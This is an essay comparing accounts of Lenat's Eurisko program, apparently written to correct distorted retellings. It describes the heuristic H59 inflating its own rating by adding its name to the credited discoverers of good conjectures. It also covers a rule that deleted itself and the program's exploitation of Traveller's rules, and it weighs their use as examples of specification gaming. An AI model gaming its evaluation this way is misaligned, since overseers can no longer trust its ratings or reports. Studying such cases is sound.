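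But Lenat does not mention the suggestion in the 1983 paper, even though he discusses both the Traveller loopholes and the program's strangest bugs there. He does describe another project that might lie behind the memory. In the summer of 1981, a student or colleague whom he names as Ramano Rao used Eurisko for the first parts of a programme to invent new games. It was meant to make up rules, simulate the game and judge how interesting it was. Lenat was speaking 35 years later and could have confused the two projects, or Eurisko could have made the suggestion just as he said. There is no known record of it from the time.

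A recent web page, *The Program That Invented Its Own Rules*, has a more serious problem. It quotes Lenat as saying of Eurisko's designs that "the human players assumed they were mistakes — until the machines started winning". The page gives no source, and the quotation is not in his 1983 paper, Johnson's profile or either of the 2002 magazine articles. It is also an odd thing for Lenat to have said, because there was one program, not several machines, and he had played the matches himself. A person or text generator probably made it up from the true detail that other players had jeered at the fleets.

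The same page dates the two wins to 1983, the year Lenat's paper came out and the first year he did not compete. This mistake is easy to spot and does little harm. The quotation could do more harm, since a writer who copied it would seem to have Lenat's own testimony about what his opponents thought.

### Versions of H59

In Lenat's paper, H59 added its name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth. The real discoverers apparently stayed on the list.

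In Johnson's account, the heuristic searched the pool of new concepts, found those with the highest Worth and put its own name in their MyCreator slots. The change from conjectures to concepts looks minor, but the change from discoverers to creators could matter, because MyCreator holds a single name in the units that Lenat printed. If the heuristic overwrote that name, it took all the credit and erased the record of who had made the concept. If it added its own name beside the first, the result was much the same as in Lenat's version.

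Johnson may have got this detail from Lenat in their interview, or he may have taken the paper's word "discoverers" to mean the MyCreator slot, which he had already explained to his readers. The paper is the safer source for what H59 did, because Lenat wrote it himself, closer to the event and for people who knew how such programs worked.

Eurisko made a rule whose action happened to raise the rule's own rating, and a high rating helped the rule to survive. Johnson concluded that this heuristic "in effect, had learned how to cheat". "Learned" suggests that it got better with practice, and "cheat" that it knew what it was supposed to do, but nothing in Lenat's account supports either. Johnson's "in effect" allows for this, but people who repeat the phrase can easily drop those words. Lenat's own term, "finessing", also hints at cunning, though he used it for the type of fault, not for a plan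 that H59 had.

In 1988, Miller and Drexler called H59 a "parasite", which fits well and doesn't imply that it had a plan. The LessWrong wiki compares it to a virus, which fits less well because H59 spread only its name, not copies of itself.

Alex_Altair and colleagues also write that H59 named itself as the creator of "other useful heuristics". That would be a different fault from claiming credit for conjectures, because H59 would then have looked like a productive source of new rules. Their claim that the trick would lead Eurisko to use the heuristic more often is better supported, since a higher Worth did have that effect.

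Krakovna's list describes a game-playing agent that gains points by falsely adding its name as the author of valuable items. This seems to combine H59 with the Traveller story. H59 was one rule among many and did not play a game. Lenat reported it as a result of Eurisko's work on heuristics, with no connection to the fleets. Describing it as a game-playing agent may lead readers to assume that it wanted the points.

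The story of the rule that deleted itself changed in a similar way. Richard Forsyth told it in a 1984 book on expert systems, which Kenyon quotes on a web page. In Forsyth's version, Eurisko found that human rules tended to be better than its own, made a rule to delete every machine-made rule, and luckily deleted that rule first. Lenat gave no such reason and wrote only that the rule arose during an ill-advised experiment. Forsyth's reason is plausible, since Eurisko recorded who had made each rule and could have compared their ratings, but he may have come up with it himself.

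Lenat also wrote that the rule was "one of the first" removed, so Eurisko may have removed other heuristics before it. Forsyth cited the episode as an example of "rudimentary self-consciousness". It is weak evidence for that, because the rule's condition happened to match its own record, just as a program that deletes all files over a certain age will also delete itself if it is old enough.

### The main changes compared

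| Account | What it claims | The 1983 paper or the 1981 fleet list | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson, 1984 | H59 wrote its name in the MyCreator slots of the best concepts | It joined the discoverers of good conjectures | Possibly, if Johnson had more detail from Lenat |
| Forsyth, 1984 | The rule against machine-made rules deleted itself first | It was one of the first to go | Yes, but the paper does not confirm it |
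| Drexler, 1986 | Lenat culled designs each morning | He weeded out heuristics | Yes, he may have done both |
| MIT Technology Review, 2002 | Agile little ships won in 1981 | Most ships were slow and armoured | No, though it fits 1982 |
| Stanford Magazine, 2002 | Eurisko parsed the rule book | Lenat typed in 146 units | No |
| Gladwell, 2009 | The 1981 ships had no defence, and Lenat gave no advice | Most had 18 points of armour, and he reviewed the runs | No |
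| *Wired*, 2016 | Eurisko suggested changing the game's rules | No mention | Possibly |
| LessWrong wiki | H59 claimed to have created useful heuristics | It claimed conjectures | Only if it did both |
| Encyclopedia entry | The 1982 strategy was much the same | The second fleet was nearly the opposite | No |
| Krakovna's list, from 2018 | H59 was a game-playing agent | It was a heuristic, with no reported link to a game | No |
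| *The Program That Invented Its Own Rules* | Both wins came in 1983 | They came in 1981 and 1982 | No |

How much an error matters depends on what the writer wanted the story to show. Gladwell used the Eurisko story in an article about underdogs. *How underdogs win*, a blogger's summary, gives his thesis as the idea that hard work and unconventional tactics can beat a stronger opponent. Defenceless boats and a program working without human help suit that thesis better than armoured asteroids and a Stanford professor with access to Xerox's computers. The corrections don't undermine the point about hard work, since Lenat and Eurisko had prepared far more than most entrants could have, but they make it much less clear that the two were underdogs.

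Stanford Magazine used the tournament to introduce Cyc, drawing the lesson that computers that know little can't learn much. It left out the morning reviews, though a program that needed daily correction would have illustrated that lesson better than one that won by itself.

The reviews matter most where writers present Eurisko as an ancestor of self-improving AI, as the LessWrong wiki and *The Program That Invented Its Own Rules* do. A program that improves while a person removes its bad rules every morning is a much weaker example of self-improvement than one that improves alone. The wiki article includes Lenat's corrections, so its readers can take them into account, but *The Program That Invented Its Own Rules* omits them.

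For a list of specification gaming examples, the errors about the ships matter less than the mistake about H59. The fleets won by using the rules in ways the game's designers had not foreseen, whether or not the ships were armoured. H59 is the clearer example, because the fleets at least did what Lenat wanted. Calling H59 a game-playing agent hides the fact that it exploited the program's own system for judging ideas.
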